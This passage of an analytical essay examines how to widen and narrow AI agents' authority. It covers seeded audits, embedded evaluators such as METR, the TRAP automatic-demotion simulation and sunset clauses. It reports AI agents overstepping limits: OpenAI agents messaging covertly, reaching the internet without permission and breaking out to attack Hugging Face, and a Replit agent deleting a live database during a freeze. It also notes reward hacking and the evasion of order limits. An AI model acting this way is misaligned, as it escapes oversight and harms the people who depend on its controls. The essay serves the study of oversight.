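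The main limitation is that the test only shows whether the manager catches errors similar to the planted ones. If the company plants orders with an extra zero in the price, she may catch them all and still miss a supplier who charges 15% too much. The test should therefore use real errors from audits, including some that the panel's members find difficult. People who want the agent promoted should not write the test, because an easy one makes the case for promotion look stronger. Staff may also learn to recognise planted orders and warn one another. The ordering system has to stop any planted order that the manager approves, so that the company doesn't pay for it.

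Seeded checks also damage goodwill, because staff may feel that their employer is trying to trick them, especially if the results affect their pay. The purchasing company could announce the practice in advance and respond to a poor result by sending the manager fewer orders. If she catches 90% of the faults when she gets 20 orders a day and 10% when she gets 200, the main problem is her workload.

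### Reviewers from outside the company

All these designs can fail if the people who apply them also want the boundaries widened. The FDA, the NRC and the FAA are at least separate from the companies they regulate and have legal powers, though the FAA delegated much of the certification work on the 737 MAX to Boeing. AI developers have begun to involve outsiders voluntarily.

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six employees of METR company equipment, a workspace in its offices and the use of its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. It therefore lets outsiders see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. Anthropic also works with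 the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, but gives them less access than METR and narrower rights to publish. In November, OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with four organisations. The arrangements compare as follows:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors | METR, SecureBio and Accenture | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
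| Access | Similar to an employee's for METR; less for the others | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto but can require some redactions; the others have narrower rights | Assessors publish independently; OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
| Power to stop a widening | None announced | None announced |

Anthropic's arrangement with METR appears to offer broader access, which matters because an assessor with a narrow scope can examine only the problems the company has thought of. Both companies use several assessors with different specialities, so one may find a problem that another misses. METR works with both companies, so it may notice if one has let its standards slip below the other's. But if METR became too close to the companies it assesses, that would weaken both arrangements.

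Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, stresses that the company can't veto METR's reports. The first test of that freedom came three weeks later, with METR's heavily redacted assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This right is valuable because, although readers still can't check the conclusion, they know how much of the argument is missing, which they couldn't tell from a report with undisclosed cuts.

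Delays could matter as much as redactions. A report on a wider boundary is most useful before the widening takes effect. If it appears three months later, users and staff will already rely on the new arrangement, and the developer may have moved to another model.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), the critic SE Gyges argues that it is not, because METR lacks independence and staff and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Gyges wrote in September, after Amodei had promised the arrangement and compared it with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its employees have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to decline the audit.

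The point about staff is serious but not decisive. Six people can't inspect more than a tiny fraction of the billion or so decisions Anthropic's agents make in a month, but they don't need to if they can test the monitors that do, for instance by planting harmful actions and seeing whether anyone responds. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face says in EconoTimes' report that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. The objection about social ties is harder to dismiss, because few people outside the industry's circle know enough to do the work. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially, but the criteria don't cover friendship.

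METR has less authority over Anthropic than bank supervisors have over banks. Bank supervisors work for agencies that can order a bank to stop a practice, and the bank can't ask them to leave. METR can tell the public that a widening was a mistake, but Anthropic can go ahead anyway. An airline that wants to fly further from an airport has to wait until the regulator agrees, so an unfinished review keeps the boundary where it is. But an unfinished review by an embedded assessor doesn't stop an AI developer from widening its agents' authority.

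A developer could reverse that default without waiting for a law. It could commit to making certain widenings, such as letting agents change their own monitoring, only after an outside assessor had agreed in writing. Assessors would have to explain their refusals as well as their approvals, since a reviewer who is never blamed for delays may block too much. The developer could still drop the commitment later, as Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but it would have to do so publicly, and an assessor working inside the company would know why.

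## Review designs that can take authority back

An assessor who can refuse to widen an agent's authority is little help if the agent gets worse after the widening. Someone then has to notice the decline, decide that it matters and cut the limit. At the purchasing company, that job falls to the panel that raised the limit, and its members have got used to orders going out without delay. The company can depend less on the panel's willingness to make the cut by adopting a rule that cuts the limit automatically, or by giving the agent's authority an expiry date.

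### Automatic demotion

Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, simulated an automatic rule called TRAP, short for Trust-Responsive Authorization Policy. At regular intervals, TRAP combines three estimates between 0 and 1 into a readiness score. They are the trust the agent currently deserves ($T$), the stability of its behaviour ($S$) and the risk in its surroundings ($R$):

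$$g = 0.5T + 0.3S - 0.2R$$

Each score corresponds to one of six levels of authority, numbered 0 to 5, with dividing lines at 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80. The agent's actual level changes as follows:

1. If readiness has fallen by more than 0.10 since the last reading, the agent drops immediately to the level that matches its new score, unless it is already lower.
2. If readiness is at least 0.05 above the top of the agent's current level for three readings in a row, the agent moves up one level.
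3. In all other cases, the level stays the same.

TRAP is designed to make an agent gain authority slowly and lose it at once, the opposite of a ratchet. In 100 simulated histories, the agent's condition collapsed at reading 40 and began to recover at reading 60. TRAP always cut the agent's authority in the same interval as the collapse, while a symmetric rule, which needs three readings in a row to move in either direction, reacted two intervals later. TRAP also began to restore authority sooner than the symmetric rule, after 10.7 intervals on average instead of 17.1, but it more often did so while trust was still low.

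Shihab and colleagues then spread the same decline over 5, 10 or 20 intervals, and counted how many of the 20 intervals before recovery the agent spent at a higher level than its readiness supported:

| Rule | Sudden drop | Over 5 intervals | Over 10 | Over 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAP | 0.81 | 18.92 | 18.15 | 15.89 |
| Symmetric rule | 9.79 | 10.12 | 10.28 | 9.85 |
| Level never changes | 19.85 | 19.05 | 17.89 | 15.41 |

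TRAP almost stopped working when readiness declined gradually. Readiness fell by about 0.31 in total, or about 0.015 per interval over 20 intervals, far below the 0.10 drop that triggers a cut. TRAP lowered the agent's level in four of the 100 histories with a five-interval decline and in none with a longer one. For the two longer declines, it did slightly worse than a rule that never changes the level, because in five histories it had raised the agent's level before the decline began. Its figure is lower for the slowest decline only because readiness took longer to fall below the agent's level.

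The simulation used synthetic signals, with no real agent and no actual permissions attached to the levels, but the weakness doesn't depend on the simulation. Under TRAP, only a sharp drop can lower an agent's level, so an agent that declines slowly enough can become useless or dangerous and keep all its authority.

### Measuring how much history matters

TRAP can also give different authority to two agents in the same present condition. Shihab and colleagues measure this with a *path-dependence index*. Let $\lambda(h)$ be the level an agent holds at the end of history $h$. For a present condition $x$, the index is the gap between the highest and lowest levels that any history ending in $x$ can produce:

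$$\text{PDI}(x) = \max_h \lambda(h) - \min_h \lambda(h)$$

An index of zero means that history makes no difference. In all 50 conditions tested, the index was at least 3 out of a maximum of 5. In one condition with a readiness of 0.536, for example, one agent held level 0 and another held level 3.

This gap would narrow with time. If readiness stayed at 0.536, TRAP would promote the lower agent to level 2 after six more readings, but no further, because level 3 requires three readings of at least 0.55. The other agent would stay at level 3 indefinitely. An agent whose readiness had declined slowly from a higher value could keep level 4.

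A high index isn't always a fault, because it measures the widest possible gap rather than the typical one, and some of that gap may reflect earned trust. The index is most useful as a warning to reviewers that an agent's level under such a rule is a poor guide to its current condition.

### A floor as well as a tripwire

Suppose the purchasing company's software cuts the agent's limit whenever the share of clean orders falls by more than two percentage points in a month. An agent whose share falls one point a month, from 99% to 87% over a year, never triggers a cut. If the software also had a floor, cutting the limit whenever fewer than 98% of orders are clean, it would cut this agent's limit in the second month, provided the audits were accurate. Shihab and colleagues suggest adding a trigger of this kind to TRAP but have not tested it.

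The floor, like the baseline for a review, has to be fixed. A floor of "two points below last quarter's average" would fall whenever the agent's average fell. OpenAI used an absolute trigger, the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, when it slowed the release of its Astra model in August 2026. Astra had played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

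A floor also needs enough data. If an agent's orders are always 99% clean and the company audits 100 a month, the measured share of clean orders still has a 63% chance of falling below 98% at least once a year. If the company audits 1,000 a month, the chance is about 2%. A company that can't afford audits that large could wait for two poor months in a row before cutting an agent's authority, but a bad agent would then keep its authority for longer.

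### Authority that expires

An automatic rule can act only on what somebody measures, but an expiry date works without any measurement because the authority ends unless someone renews it. This shifts the burden of proof to whoever wants to keep the authority. Suppose the evidence clearly supports the purchasing agent's limit at 60% of reviews, clearly counts against it at 10% and is unclear at 30%. If the panel follows clear evidence and otherwise lets the default stand, a permanent limit survives 90% of reviews and an expiring one survives 60%.

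Legislators have long used this device, which they call a *sunset clause*. The legal scholar Jacob Gersen argued in *Temporary Legislation* (2007) that temporary laws have an advantage when a risk is new, because lawmakers can decide again once they know more. But the second decision isn't necessarily more careful. Britain's Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism Act of 1974 within days of the Birmingham pub bombings. The Act was due to last six months, but Parliament kept renewing or re-enacting it until permanent legislation replaced it in 2000. The US Congress created a temporary tax credit for research in 1981 and extended it more than a dozen times before making it permanent in 2015.

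Renewal becomes routine when the people who benefit are organised and nobody has to produce new evidence. In *The Sun Also Rises* (2006), the tax scholar Rebecca Kysar argued that expiry dates in the tax code also give politicians repeated chances to collect contributions from groups that want a renewal. The purchasing agent's users would only have to remind the panel each month how much work would stop if the limit lapsed, without paying anyone.

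Still, sunset clauses sometimes have an effect. The US Patriot Act of 2001 put expiry dates on 16 surveillance provisions. Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006, but debate over a later deadline helped end the bulk collection of Americans' phone records in 2015. The provisions that were still temporary lapsed in March 2020 because Congress and the president failed to agree on a renewal, rather than because of a finding that the powers were useless or harmful. Texas has had more systematic results. A commission there reports on each state agency before its expiry date, and the legislature has abolished dozens of agencies since 1977.

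An expiry date therefore does little if the review it forces almost always ends in renewal. If a panel renews a permission 98% of the time whatever the evidence, the permission will last for 50 reviews on average, or more than four years of monthly meetings. The purchasing company could require evidence gathered since the last renewal and a separate vote on each permission, so that a dubious one can't pass in a bundle with useful ones. When a permission expires, the agent should fall back to an earlier limit, such as $500, rather than to zero, because a panel will renew almost anything if the alternative is a complete shutdown.

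### Cruise and the all-or-nothing permit

California's treatment of the robotaxi company Cruise shows how quickly a regulator can take authority back when it controls the permit. On 10 August 2023, the state's Public Utilities Commission allowed Cruise to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours. A week later, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. The Department of Motor Vehicles asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and the company agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night.

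On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless operation. It said the cars were not safe for public use and that the company had misrepresented safety information. The DMV and Cruise disagreed about whether the company had shown officials the whole video at their first meeting.

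The California DMV suspended Cruise's permits 22 days after the accident, while the FAA grounded the 737 MAX nearly five months after the first crash, and only after a second. Cruise never resumed driverless service in California, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Because Cruise left the market, we can't tell from this case how the DMV would have handled a request to restore the permits. Narrowed boundaries tend to widen again at that stage.

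A full suspension can help destroy a company, so a regulator with no other formal power may hesitate to use it for smaller problems. The smaller cut in August depended on Cruise agreeing to a request. California's later rules, which the DMV first proposed in April 2025, add intermediate steps, such as limits on fleet size, location, speed or weather.

Partial restrictions make it reasonable to act earlier. Suppose, with invented figures, that suspending a permit would cost a company and its passengers $10 million, while halving the fleet would cost $3 million and prevent half the expected harm. A regulator that weighs only costs against harm would halve the fleet once the expected harm exceeded $6 million. If suspension were its only option, it would not act until the expected harm exceeded $10 million. An AI agent's boundary has many dimensions, so its reviewers have even more ways to restrict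 it slightly.

### Amazon's 90 days

Amazon added restrictions in March 2026 after a series of outages in its online shop. According to Fortune (2026), Dave Treadwell, who runs the shop's technology, reportedly wrote that senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon disputed this, telling Canadian Occupational Safety (*Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*) that there was no such requirement for every AI-assisted change.

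Amazon also disputed the role of AI, saying that only one incident involved an AI tool, which had given inaccurate advice based on an outdated internal wiki, and that AI-written code caused none of the incidents. Particle.news' *Amazon Imposes 90-Day Code Safety Reset After Retail Outages* reports that internal documents at first mentioned changes made with generative AI, and that someone later removed this. If Amazon's account is right, the new rules were mainly a response to poor control over changes of every kind.

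The rules are less controversial. For 90 days, changes to about 335 critical systems needed additional documentation and review by two people, and executives audited the systems. NDTV quotes Treadwell as calling these "temporary safety practices" that would introduce "controlled friction".

Amazon therefore put the expiry date on the restriction. After 90 days, the looser rules return unless someone argues for keeping the stricter ones, and by then the outages that would support that argument are three months old. If the two-person reviews work, they will also have reduced outages in the meantime, which makes the reviews look unnecessary. A temporary restriction can be sensible while engineers fix a known fault, but it should end when they have shown that the fault is gone, rather than on a preset date.

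It is unclear whether the controls outlasted their 90 days, as later news from Amazon mostly concerns other matters. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook*, reports that by November the company's guidelines emphasised results for customers over how much AI engineers use. Meanwhile, a team in Amazon's cloud business had taken an AI model from concept to public release in less than a week. This suggests that speed was still a priority, but in a part of the company the reset did not cover.

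### OpenAI after the break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents had broken their boundary more than once before they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) traces the sequence using the company's technical report. In late May, an internal team saw agents leaving one another messages through a shared internal tool and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring system flagged the messages, and on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. According to OpenAI's report, the agents compromised the tool in early July and caused an outage. At one point, the message board was wiped and the agents rebuilt it, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

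The company concluded that "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response. People had seen agents cross a boundary and the work had continued, so the company had tolerated earlier incidents in the ordinary sense of the word.

It is harder to say whether this was normalization of deviance. As in the O-ring reviews, a surprising event did no visible damage and work continued. But the warnings came within about six weeks, and the team that noticed the first may not have handled the second. If the on-call staff did not know about the May warning, the problem was closer to structural secrecy. It also matters how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed that their models hacked real systems during testing too, so OpenAI's safeguards were probably not unusually weak for the industry.

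Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who generally play down claims of AI catastrophe, argue in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026) that known methods of control would have prevented the break-in. They admit that they had been too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions, and they now call for standards for how those companies are organised.

OpenAI narrowed its agents' authority quickly once it understood what had happened. It halted all research-cluster work in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then decided one workload at a time what could resume. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Work on customer products continued, according to Fortune (2026), so the cuts applied to the environment where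 the failure had occurred.

In June, an evaluation continued because staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new rules, if a monitor reports a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. This shifts the burden of proof to those who want to continue, as an expiry date does.

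The halts were temporary, but the stricter conditions have lasted so far. In September, OpenAI decided not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, saying it "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) reports that the company held it back because the agent did not stay within the scope of its tasks. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described resuming frontier training behind stronger barriers. The company had used its own best models to attack these barriers, and the models still found ways around some of the isolation.

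This is better than simply returning to the old rules, but a few months is a short test. OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny, with state attorneys general asking for documents. The decisive test is whether OpenAI keeps the 30-minute rule after a long run of false alarms that each interrupt an expensive experiment.

### Why a cut may not restore the old position

A company can restore an old limit in a minute, but it may need months to recover the staff time and knowledge that made the limit work. Suppose the purchasing panel cuts the limit from $7,276 back to $500, and 1,200 orders a month again need a manager's approval. At four minutes each, that is 80 hours of work a month, or half of one person's job. If the manager who used to approve them has moved on, somebody else has to learn which suppliers overcharge. Anyone who stayed may have lost some skill, though the evidence on that is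 mixed. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* complains similarly that Amazon wanted more human oversight from fewer people.

Other work also adapts to the wider boundary. Once orders go out within minutes, the warehouse may keep less stock, and a two-day wait for approval that was a nuisance a year ago would then stop production. *One engineer, 50 agents* (Doerrfeld, 2026) describes such changes in the team that builds Amazon's Kiro agent, where engineers now concentrate on planning and design. An engineer who directs 50 agents can't go back to approving each one's actions without stopping most of the agents.

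Agents can also carry the effects of their earlier permissions. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, gave an agent a written self-description that told it to be careful, then replaced it with one that favoured quick, decisive answers. The agent stored memories while users rewarded it for speed and confidence. Tallam then restored the careful description, left the memories in place and had another AI model score the agent's answers to five risky tasks, such as handling a suspicious payment. The score for decisiveness was 2.0 at the start, 7.0 after the change and 5.4 after the restoration. The share of the shift that remained was therefore

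$$\frac{5.4 - 2.0}{7.0 - 2.0} = 0.68$$

A reviewer who read the agent's instructions would have seen the original careful text, even though about two-thirds of the change in behaviour remained. The experiment was small, used a single family of older models, and changed the agent's style, not its permissions. But the purchasing agent could easily store a note that large orders from a certain supplier never need approval. After the company cut its authority back, the agent might split a $900 order in two to get the usual result. The company could restore the agent's memory from a copy made before it widened that authority, but the agent would lose anything useful it had learned since.

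Training affects a model more deeply than memory does. OpenAI found that some of its training had rewarded agents for exploiting weaknesses in their environment when the proper tools weren't working. Better barriers can contain a model with this habit, but they don't remove the habit.

Narrowing an agent's authority may also fail because nothing enforces the new limits. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a business founder's live database during a freeze on all changes, an incident in Wang and colleagues' collection. The freeze temporarily narrowed the agent's authority to almost nothing, but the agent still had the access it needed to delete the data. Enforcing the limits requires removing credentials, cancelling queued actions and applying the same limits to any other agents to which the first has passed work. Even then, payments and messages that have already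 gone out can't be recalled.

Companies can preserve their ability to return to a lower limit by practicing it regularly. The purchasing company could go back to the $500 limit for one week every quarter and record how many orders pile up, who can check them and what goes wrong. If the week goes very badly, the panel has learned that it can no longer reverse the increase, and that it should demand more evidence before raising the limit again.

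### The costs of narrowing too readily

A simple rule that cuts authority at every sign of trouble would be expensive to follow. OpenAI reported that its new security work caused great cost and delays to its research, and that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers. A developer that slows down alone may also lose business. Fortune (2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic in September as competing to look the most careful without slowing so much that customers left for a more capable product.

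How much evidence a cut should need depends on the cost of each mistake. Let $C$ be the cost of a needless cut, $L$ the loss from failing to make a necessary one, and $p$ the probability that the agent has really got worse. Cutting is the better choice when

$$pL > (1-p)C, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{C}{C+L}$$

If needlessly cutting the agent's authority costs the purchasing company $1,000 in extra work and failing to make a needed cut costs $20,000 in bad orders, the panel should cut as soon as the probability that a cut is needed exceeds about 5%. If the agent orders medicine for a hospital, where a delay can do as much harm as a wrong order, the threshold should be about 50%. The case for fast, automatic demotion is therefore strongest where people can easily take over and the agent's mistakes are hard to undo.

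An automatic retreat can itself be dangerous. The Cruise car dragged the pedestrian because it was designed to pull over after a collision, which is usually the safest thing to do. An agent that loses its permissions halfway through moving a database may leave the data in a worse state than if it had finished. Designers need to decide in advance which tasks an agent may complete after losing its permissions, and who takes over the rest.

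Frequent cuts to an AI's authority also change how people behave. Staff who lose a useful tool whenever they report a problem will report fewer problems, and users who face constant interruptions look for ways to switch the checks off, as many users of Claude Code did. The purchasing company could make staff less reluctant to report problems by keeping cuts small and ending them as soon as someone has found and fixed the cause. If a clerk reported an overpriced order, her colleagues would then face a few days of slower purchases from one supplier, instead of losing the whole $7,276 limit.
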